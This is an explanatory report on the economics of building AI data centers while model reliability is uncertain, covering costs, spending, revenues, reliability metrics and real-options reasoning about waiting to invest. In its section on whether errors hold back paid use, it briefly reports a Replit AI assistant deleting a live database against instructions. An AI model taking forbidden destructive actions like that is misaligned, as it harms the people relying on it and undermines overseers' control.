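# Investing in AI infrastructure while model reliability remains uncertain

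## What is being built and what is still unknown

AI infrastructure consists of the specialized chips used to train AI models and run them for customers, the data centers that house the chips, and the equipment that brings in electricity. A small number of companies, most of them American, are now spending so much on it that, as a share of the economy, their spending is on course to pass that of the American railroad boom of the nineteenth century.

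The return on this spending depends on how much work people hand over to AI models, which depends on how far they can trust the results. The models are already very capable, but nobody yet knows how soon businesses can give them long or consequential work without checking the output. Builders have to decide how fast to build before they know. Economists study this kind of choice as investment under uncertainty. A firm can spend now, later or in stages, it cannot recover some of what it spends, and it learns more as time passes.

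In this report, reliability means how dependably a model does a task correctly. A reliable model does the task the same way each time and still does it correctly under changed conditions, with warning when it may fail and limited harm when it does. The term always refers to models, not to the electricity grid.

### What an AI data center consists of

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or, for the largest, gigawatts (1 GW = 1,000 MW). *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion, based on a typical campus one-fifth that size.

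About 167 of the 200 MW entering such a campus reach the computing equipment, and cooling and other overhead use the rest. That is enough for roughly 1,170 racks, cabinets that each hold 72 AI chips and draw about 142 kilowatts. A rack in an older data center often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts. Ordinary air cooling cannot remove the new racks' heat, so operators increasingly pipe liquid directly to the chips. Many existing buildings would need extensive refitting to house these racks. Running continuously, the campus uses about as much electricity as 170,000 American households.

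| Part | Cost for 200 MW | Scaled to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment: racks of AI chips, networking, storage | $5.6 billion | $28 billion |
| Building and cooling | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
| Power connection: substations, transmission upgrades, grid hookup | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion |

About two-thirds of spending on AI infrastructure goes into computing equipment. Google's accounts show nearly the same split. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. The power connection costs the least but often takes the longest, since grid capacity and permits can take several years to secure.

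A campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how construction can diverge from plans. It is part of Stargate, a building program for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to Palladium (2026), the site's planned 1.2 GW would be enough to power roughly a million homes. The developers first expected to finish in March 2026, but the site may not have full power until the middle of 2027. They had also arranged to add nearly another gigawatt, but the expansion fell through even though the papers were drawn up and financing was in place.

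Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the United States will complete 183 GW of capacity by 2032 and another 118 GW after that. Spending would total about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, including early spending on the later campuses, and would average 3.6% of GDP a year. An earlier draft from Van Nieuwerburgh gives figures of about 2.4% of GDP for railroads between 1865 and 1890, 1.6% for interstate highways between 1956 and 1973, and 0.8% for telecom networks between 1996 and 2003. Unlike these historical figures, the AI figure assumes that developers carry out their plans, and Abilene is a reason to treat it as a measure of what they intend to spend.

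### Spending and commitments

Hyperscalers are the companies that run data centers at the largest scale. The main American ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet, which owns Google. Their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025.

At the end of October 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion this year, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Fitzgerald puts the total at $720–740 billion, excluding Oracle. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion, but attributed the cut to late deliveries of outside capacity. All the signs point to higher spending in 2027. Amazon's management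 told analysts that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the opportunity had not come in that form. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to increase their spending from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for all this with the cash their businesses generated, but the surplus is disappearing. The combined free cash flow (operating cash minus capital expenditure) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell to about $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

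Annual spending also understates the companies' long-term commitments. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg tally showing that the five American hyperscalers had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October. Leases that have not yet begun make up $1.3 trillion of the total, and orders for equipment, energy and other things make up $1.9 trillion. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. The total is a rough measure because each company reports its commitments differently, some leases run for 30 years, and some of the money is unrelated to data centers.

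### What the AI developers earn

Much of this capacity serves AI developers, the companies that train models and sell access to them. Google and Meta also develop models and can fund them with advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund theirs, so their sales are the most direct evidence of what customers will pay for AI. Both companies report an annualized run rate, which projects revenue from a short recent period over a full year.

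OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. In October, Mills (2026) found in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that earlier reports had put the figure about $20 billion too high. OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing" and points out that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter. It also lost $13.5 billion on operations in its latest quarter, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

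Anthropic is larger and growing faster. Its run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which draws on a securities filing. Recorded revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. Run rates exceed recorded revenue whenever a business is growing, and they would fall as quickly as they rose if customers cut back.

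Together the two run rates come to about $131 billion, less than a fifth of what four hyperscalers plan to spend this year, but that spending buys assets that last for years and also serve search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers. The yearly cost of owning and running the equipment is a better yardstick. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates this cost at $8.5 billion for a data center with 1 GW of computing equipment. After overhead, the 183 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh projects would power about 152 GW of such equipment, which would cost around $1.3 trillion a year at Epoch AI's rate. That is ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic now take in. This calculation combines two separate models and holds today's costs fixed, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. Other customers would cover part of the cost, but paid use of AI would still have to grow several times over to support a buildout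 of that size.

### The open question about reliability

Whether use grows that much depends largely on what customers let the models do. Businesses already pay for help with programming, accounting and many other tasks. Suppose a model prepares a set of monthly accounts correctly 95 times in 100. If an accountant can't tell which five sets are wrong without checking all hundred, the firm saves much less than the model's accuracy would suggest. The cost of checking an AI system's output before relying on it is called the verification cost. If the model made far fewer errors, or flagged the doubtful cases, the firm could check only a few sets and might give the model longer jobs as well. Longer jobs need more computing. Anthropic reports that its agentic products, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own, use more computing than its other products.

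Two investors can agree about what today's models can do and still disagree about how many data centers the world will need in 2030. One might expect businesses to stop checking most routine work within two years, while the other expects the last few errors to be hard to eliminate and thinks that hospitals, banks and courts will keep having people check the work for a decade. Researchers measure reliability, but measuring current models can't establish when a bank's risk officer will approve future ones.

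Economic statistics also do not yet show whether the AI buildout is well judged or excessive, because in both cases the spending would come before any measurable gains. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), heavy investment ahead of measurable productivity gains is characteristic of general-purpose technologies, the few inventions, such as electricity, that find uses across the whole economy. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, calls the productivity payoff potentially large but still uncertain and uneven.

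### Terms for an investment decision

Four terms from economics make the choice easier to discuss. The net present value (NPV) of a project is its expected future receipts, discounted to today, minus its cost. If a project costs I now and brings in R₁, R₂ and so on up to R_T over the next T years, and the investor could earn a yearly return r elsewhere, then

NPV = −I + R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + … + R_T/(1 + r)^T

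The textbook rule is to invest when the net present value is positive. A household that spends $1,000 on insulation, saves $300 a year for five years and could otherwise earn 10% on its money comes out $137 ahead in present value. If it saves only $250 a year, it comes out $52 behind, so a modest error in forecasting the savings can reverse the decision.

A sunk cost is money that someone has spent and cannot recover, such as the price of a nonrefundable concert ticket. An investment is irreversible if most of its cost is sunk once the buyer makes it. A fitted kitchen is one example, because cabinets cut for one room have little resale value.

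A real option is the right, without the obligation, to invest, expand, delay, stage or abandon a project later. The word "real" distinguishes such rights from the options that traders buy on shares. A family that buys a house with a large garden, for example, can build an extension later if it needs the room. Similarly, a company that owns a site with a grid connection but has not yet ordered the chips holds a real option.

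### Who sets the pace

Four groups decide how fast construction goes, and they do not face the same losses.

AI developers order computing capacity years before they know who will pay for it. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, of which EconoTimes reports that about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it does not use. Its customers have made no such commitments, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, which cites the company's prospectus. A developer could run out of cash if it orders too much capacity, or lose customers to a rival if it orders too little. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI both have reserves. *Anthropic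 Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's at about $131 billion before its stock market listing in November. OpenAI has $130 billion and expects to burn $45 billion this year.

Hyperscalers supply AI developers with data centers and chips. Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division. Adding Anthropic's commitments to the hyperscalers' $3 trillion would therefore count some data centers twice, once as the hyperscaler's cost and once as Anthropic's commitment to cover it. If a large developer could not pay, the hyperscaler would be left with aging chips and long leases. But a hyperscaler that built too little to meet demand would lose cloud business to competitors that had built more.

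Banks, insurers and private credit funds lend against a developer's or hyperscaler's long-term promise to pay, with the chips and buildings as collateral, as Epoch AI describes in its work on AI financing. A lender earns only interest, however well AI does, but it can lose its principal if the tenant fails when the collateral has also lost value. Losses could spread because the same insurers, asset managers and pension funds hold several kinds of this debt at once, according to Simone Lenzu of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in the Liberty Street Economics post *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026).

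Utilities and their regulators control access to electricity. If a utility builds lines and power plants for a campus that never opens, or that opens at half its planned size, regulators decide whether the utility's shareholders or its other customers pay for them. Regulators answer to households that already worry about their electricity bills. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, disagrees with critics who blame data centers for higher bills, and instead faults the rules for recovering grid costs. Regulators who are too cautious can also do harm by sending the investment and its tax revenue to another state.

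## How model reliability affects what a data center can earn

A data center earns money when customers pay to run models on its chips, so its revenue depends on how many tasks they run, how much computing each task uses and the price of that computing. Model errors affect both the number of tasks and the computing per task, sometimes in opposite directions.

### Errors in long tasks

Many jobs consist of steps that depend on one another. An AI agent booking a business trip on its own might read a calendar, choose a flight and enter the traveler's name, and a mistake in any of these steps spoils the trip. If each step succeeds with probability q and nobody corrects mistakes, all n steps succeed with probability qⁿ. A ten-step job therefore succeeds about 60% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99% reliable. To complete a hundred-step job 90%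 of the time, the agent can fail only about one step in 950.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but often they aren't. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates gives the wrong answer. This matters most when one model checks another. Two independent models that each miss 5% of errors would both miss only one error in 400, but two copies of the same model might miss nearly all the same ones. The formula also ignores that agents notice and repair some of their own mistakes. For both reasons, it is safer to measure success on whole tasks than to calculate it from the formula.

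### How long a task models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them, then has each model attempt the same tasks several times. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. The model itself usually works several times faster than the expert. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives

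horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 16 hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is 4 hours and the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes. A model that finishes half of all two-day tasks may therefore be dependable only on very short ones.

Measured curves can be flatter than that, which widens the gap. METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, in February 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Those estimates correspond to a β of about 0.6, which would put the 99% horizon at roughly 20 seconds. That figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR publishes no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could change the result substantially. The curve also fits poorly when a model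 occasionally fails trivial tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Compounding alone would not produce such a wide gap. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who knew which tasks fell into which group could get much more from the model than its average success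 rate suggests.

By early 2026, the tests were becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, and METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The rate at which horizons grow is easier to establish than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore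 much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year.

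If the whole curve moves at this pace, the formula also gives the lag between occasional success and dependable performance. With Opus 4.6's tenfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does. The 99% horizon takes about two years if β is 1 and more than three if it is 0.6. A data center built when models first succeed at a kind of work half the time could therefore run for three years, half the life of its servers, before it can serve customers who need 99% reliability.

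### Performance on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and software can score the results. METR says a two-hour task resembles two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, who knows little of the project's background. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

Some of the November tasks required judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This method works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, as in mathematics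 and coding, and is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

Other employers' results are similarly uneven. Agents inside OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

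*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models in September, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

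These ratios probably overstate the shortfall. The benchmark figures are extrapolated, and researchers may give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in five were impossible at every length, a model could reach 80% only by completing all the others. But businesses also assign vague and occasionally impossible tasks, and they have to pay someone to find out which ones failed, so the internal figures are the better guide for forecasting revenue.

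### Reliability as distinct from accuracy

A customer cannot tell from a success rate whether failures follow a pattern. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and introduces twelve metrics for them.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the model behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Results, choice and order of actions, and resources used across repeated runs |
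| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success after tool failures, changes in data format and rewording of instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Match between stated confidence and results |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures cause? | How often it breaks rules, and how severe the consequences are |

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a model's reliability. The metric for consistent results gives a model a score of (2p − 1)² on each task, where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. Suppose one model always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half, while another succeeds half the time on every task. Both are 50% accurate, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 0. A customer can learn which jobs to give the first model, but has to check the second model's work on every job.

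Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, and the leading developers' models all scored about the same. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide the catastrophic harm done by a model that behaves well 99% of the time.

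The tests predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the newest models may do better. Naam's comparison suggests that the problem persists, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict. METR, however, has seen its 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates and expects higher success rates to follow. Neither comparison measures whether a model repeats its results or recognizes its failures, so Rabanser and colleagues' finding is still the most direct evidence on those points, though it is aging.

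### What checking costs

For a customer, reliability comes down to money. Suppose that handing a task to an AI model saves $50 of labor and costs $2. A full check costs $15, redoing a failed task costs $50, and an error that nobody catches costs $500. If the model fails on a share e of tasks, the customer's average gain per task is

unchecked: 50 − 2 − 500e = 48 − 500e

checked: 50 − 2 − 15 − 50e = 33 − 50e

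| Error rate | Gain if unchecked | Gain if checked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $43.00 | $32.50 | Run unchecked |
| 5% | $23.00 | $30.50 | Run checked |
| 20% | −$52.00 | $23.00 | Run checked |
| 70% | −$302.00 | −$2.00 | Do not use AI |

The customer does best to use the model's work unchecked when it makes errors on less than about 3.3% of tasks, to check the work when the error rate is between 3.3% and 66%, and to do the tasks without AI when the rate is above 66%.

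Removing the last few errors adds the most value. Each percentage point off the error rate is worth 50 cents a task while the customer checks everything, and $5 once the customer stops checking. A developer therefore adds $5 to the value of each task by cutting the error rate from 20% to 10%, and about $15 by cutting it from 3.3% to 0.3%.

Checking stops being worthwhile when the model's error rate falls below the cost of a check divided by the difference between the cost of an uncaught error and the cost of redoing the task. If an uncaught error costs $100, the customer can skip checks at any error rate below 30%. If it costs $50,000, as a mistake in a contract or a prescription might, the error rate must be below about 0.03%. A model can therefore be ready for unsupervised work in one business years before it is ready in another.

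Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch only 80%, the gain from checked work becomes 33 − 140e, which falls to zero at an error rate of about 24% instead of 66%. Pan and colleagues note that changing a model, its instructions or its tools can invalidate earlier evidence of reliability, so firms need to test again after each upgrade.

A model that flags its own doubtful work can save much of this cost. Suppose it fails on 5 tasks in 100 and flags 10 as doubtful, including 4 of the 5 failures. The customer checks only the flagged tasks, redoes the 4 failures and bears the loss from the fifth. The average gain is $39.50 a task, compared with $30.50 for checking everything and $23 for checking nothing. A model that flagged nothing would need an error rate of 1.7% to be worth as much without checking.

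Checking also limits how much AI a firm can use. In the example, a full check takes 30% as much labor as doing the task by hand, and redoing failures takes another 5%. An employee who used to do 100 tasks can therefore oversee at most about 286, however cheap the model becomes. If the employee checks only flagged tasks, the labor falls to about 7% and the limit rises to about 1,400. One employee can then send about five times as many tasks to a data center, even though the model's error rate hasn't changed.

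### Why better models can need more or less computing

Customers hand over more work when models are more reliable, but each finished task can also require less computing. If a task has 50 dependent steps and an agent has a 95% chance of completing each one correctly, the whole task succeeds about 7.7% of the time. An agent that starts over after every failure then needs 13 attempts on average. At 99% per step, it needs about 1.7.

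Whether anyone buys those 13 attempts depends on the cost of checking them. If each attempt is priced at $2 and takes $15 of a person's time to check, 13 attempts cost $221. That is more than the $50 saving, so the customer does not use AI and the data center sells nothing. Raising reliability to 99% a step creates demand by cutting the total to about $28, which is less than the saving.

If software can check each attempt for 10 cents, thirteen attempts cost about $27, and the customer buys them all. When the model is 99% reliable at each step, the customer pays about $3.50, and the data center's sales per finished task fall from $26 to about $3.30. The number of tasks would have to grow nearly eightfold to keep total sales the same. Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year. If the data center received the whole $2 for each attempt, covering that cost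 would take about 330 million finished tasks a year with the less reliable model and about 2.6 billion with the more reliable one.

Frequent checks weaken this effect. If software tests each step and the agent repeats only the steps that fail, a 50-step task takes about 53 steps at 95% reliability and 51 at 99%. Each task needs nearly the same amount of computing at either level, so almost any increase in the number of tasks raises total demand for computing.

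These figures are based on the assumption that each retry has an independent chance of success. GPT-5's record suggests that this is often false, since it failed every time on a third of tasks near its horizon. Retrying those tasks uses computing without producing anything, so a sensible customer gives up on them. The effect of reliability on computing demand therefore depends on how much it costs customers to check whether an attempt succeeded, how often retries help, and how many new tasks become worth giving to the model. A forecast that multiplies today's computing per task by a much larger number of tasks may overestimate demand, because the improved reliability that brings in new tasks can also reduce the number of retries per task.

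### Whether errors hold back paying use

Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 AI users around the world, in which unreliability, including the work of checking for mistakes, was the most common concern. But people who report this concern may still pay for AI.

Customers pay a great deal for coding agents, even though the agents often fail. Coding agents bring in part of Anthropic's $81 billion revenue run rate. Some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen, which would come to nearly $6 million over a working year. Their agents fail more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, but the researchers evidently still find them useful enough to justify the expense. OpenAI bears this cost itself and has strategic reasons to automate research, so ordinary customers may be willing to spend less.

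In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described rapidly rising use of agents among researchers, with people still setting priorities and judging which results to pursue. Coding suits this kind of supervision because programmers can run automatic tests, read the changes and usually undo them. Checking therefore tends to take little effort, and uncaught errors tend to do little damage. Some errors can still be severe, as when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

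In other work, a mistake may surface only after it reaches a client or the public. Pan and colleagues cite a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, and an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Such cases show that errors can be costly, but they don't give an error rate without a count of the tasks that went well. Revenue figures don't isolate the effect of errors either, since competition or prices could explain the recent pause in OpenAI's growth as easily as unreliable models could.

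The argument that errors limit paid use outside coding rests mostly on the cost of checking and on weak results in realistic tests. Coding revenue shows that customers will buy a lot of computing to run fallible models when they can catch mistakes cheaply. An investor who expects law, medicine or finance to follow coding is also assuming that checking will become cheap in those fields or that models will become reliable enough not to need it.

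## The value of waiting before an irreversible investment

A data center whose expected receipts exceed its cost passes the net present value test, but building it today can still be a mistake. If the owner could build next year instead, after learning more about how reliable models will be, they should compare building now with building later. Economists call the right to invest later the option to wait, and investing now gives up that option.

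The idea that waiting has value comes largely from environmental economics. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, as did Claude Henry in separate work. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. A government can postpone the canal and still dig it later, but it cannot restore the park after digging. It should therefore dig only if the benefits exceed all the costs, including the loss of the park, by some margin.

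Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) applied the same reasoning to business investment, and McDonald and Siegel calculated how large the margin should be. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) became the standard text.

### A two-date example

Suppose a company can build a 1 GW campus for $41 billion and must pay the whole sum at once. The campus will be worth $70 billion if models become reliable enough for customers to rely on them widely, and $20 billion if they don't. The two outcomes are equally likely, everyone will know the answer in a year, and the discount rate is 10%. The cost is Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, and the other figures are invented. For simplicity, construction is instant, the company cannot resell the campus, and each value is as of the day it builds. In billions of dollars, the two choices are worth

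build now: ½ × 70 + ½ × 20 − 41 = 4

wait a year, then build only on good news: ½ × (70 − 41)/1.1 = 13.2

Building now has a positive net present value, so it would be the right choice if the company had to build now or never. But waiting is worth $9.2 billion more. The delay costs the company about $1.3 billion because any profit arrives a year later. Waiting also lets the company avoid a 50% chance of losing $21 billion, which is worth $10.5 billion.

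Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, uses an example of the same form and counts the lost option as part of the cost of investing. By that measure, building now costs $41 billion in cash plus an option worth $13.2 billion. The total, $54.2 billion, is more than the campus's average value of $45 billion.

Pindyck also shows that hedging does not remove the reason to wait. If the company could insure itself against unreliable models at a fair price, it would own a campus worth $45 billion whether or not models became reliable. Its certain gain would be $4 billion, less than the $13.2 billion value of waiting. A tenant could persuade the company to build now by promising rent worth at least $54.2 billion, but the tenant would then bear the risk that models stay unreliable and give up its own option to wait. Anthropic takes on risk in this way when it commits to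 pay for capacity it may not use.

So far the only cost of delay is a year's interest. A campus that opens late may also be worth less, for example because customers have signed long contracts elsewhere. In the example, waiting is still the better choice unless the delay reduces the campus's good-case value of $70 billion by more than about 29%, or $20 billion.

### Why the bad case matters most

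Bernanke's rule is to make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that the investment will prove a mistake multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, delay costs $1.3 billion and the expected loss is half of $21 billion, or $10.5 billion, so the rule favors waiting. The size of the good outcome doesn't affect the expected loss, because waiting protects the company only from the bad outcome, and it can still build if the news is good. Economists call this the bad news principle.

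Changing the two outcomes shows how strong the effect is.

| Good case | Bad case | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 billion | $20 billion | $4.0 billion | $13.2 billion | Wait |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $19.0 billion | $26.8 billion | Wait |
| $70 billion | $35 billion | $11.5 billion | $13.2 billion | Wait |
| $70 billion | $39 billion | $13.5 billion | $13.2 billion | Build now |

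If the bad case is worth $20 billion, the good case would have to be worth $272 billion for building now to be as good as waiting. If the good case is worth $70 billion, the bad case would have to be worth only a little over $38 billion. An investor deciding whether to build this year therefore learns more from estimating what a campus would be worth if models fell short of expectations than from estimating how large the AI market could become.

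Greater uncertainty also favors waiting when the average outcome stays the same. If the two possible outcomes are $60 billion and $30 billion, building now is worth $4 billion and waiting is worth $8.6 billion. If they are $80 billion and $10 billion, building now is still worth $4 billion, but waiting is worth $17.7 billion. Bernanke shows that this effect holds even for investors who enjoy risk.

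*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* shows that changes limited to very high profits can leave the point at which a firm invests unchanged. However, Bernanke's model assumes that delay costs the same however good the news turns out to be. For AI, delay probably costs the most when models succeed, because a late builder then misses the most business. If a year's delay destroys 20% of the good-case value, the good case has to reach only about $91 billion, not $272 billion, for building now to match waiting. The upside therefore matters for timing if a company that waits would lose a large share of it.

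### How soon and how clearly the answer comes

Waiting is worthwhile only if the company learns something useful soon enough. Bernanke notes that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon. Suppose each year of delay reduces the campus's value by 15%. If the company gets its answer in one year, waiting is worth $8.4 billion. If the answer takes two years, waiting is worth slightly less than the $4 billion from building now, so the company should build, even though it is just as uncertain as in the one-year case.

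The evidence may also be misleading. Suppose next year's news points to the true outcome only 80% of the time, and delay again costs only interest. After good news, the campus is worth $60 billion on average, and the company builds. After bad news, it is worth $30 billion on average, and the company does not build. Waiting is worth $8.6 billion instead of $13.2 billion. If the news is right less than about 60% of the time, the company should build now. Below 58%, the news has no value because the company would build either way.

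Investors waiting to see whether models become reliable may not get good evidence soon. Another year of rising benchmark scores would be weak evidence, since Naam found that scores had run far ahead of results on companies' own work. It would be much stronger evidence if banks or hospitals stopped reviewing most of what models produce, but that might take more than a year.

Bernanke pictures an investor's knowledge as an urn of marbles. The investor adds a white marble after each favorable observation and a black one after each unfavorable one, and the share of white marbles is the estimated chance of success. If three of five marbles are white, one more observation moves the estimate from 60% to either 67% or 50%, but if 60 of 100 are white, one more observation moves it by less than one percentage point. Investors have many observations of programmers using AI but far fewer of hospitals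 relying on it without supervision, so a year of new evidence could change their estimates much more for hospitals than for programmers.

### The investment threshold

In practice, uncertainty about a project does not vanish on a known date. McDonald and Siegel assume that the value of the finished project, V, keeps changing unpredictably:

dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here α is the expected yearly growth of V, dt is a short interval of time, and dz is a random shock. The volatility, σ, is roughly the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V. The company can see the current V, and it can pay a fixed cost I to obtain the project whenever it likes. Its best policy is to wait until V reaches an investment threshold, V*, which is a multiple of the cost:

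V*/I = β/(β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

The risk-free interest rate is r. The payout rate, δ, measures the cost of delay. It equals the return investors require from a project this risky, minus α.

β describes how fast the value of the option rises with V. Before the company invests, the option is worth AV^β, where A is a constant. At the threshold, this must equal the profit from investing, so AV*^β = V* − I. The two values must also rise at the same rate there, or the company could do better by investing slightly earlier or later, so βAV*^(β−1) = 1. Combining the two conditions gives V*/β = V* − I, which rearranges to the formula for the threshold.

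Pindyck explains the payout rate with an apartment building. An investor who holds only the option to invest in the building forgoes its rent, so higher rent makes waiting more expensive. For a data center, the payout rate covers income that a later start would not make up and customers lost to competitors. Wear on the chips alone does not count, because a data center built next year would start with new ones.

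| Interest rate r | Payout rate δ | Volatility σ | β | Threshold V*/I | Value needed for a $41 billion campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 | $82 billion |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 | $153 billion |
| 4% | 20% | 40% | 3.16 | 1.5 | $60 billion |

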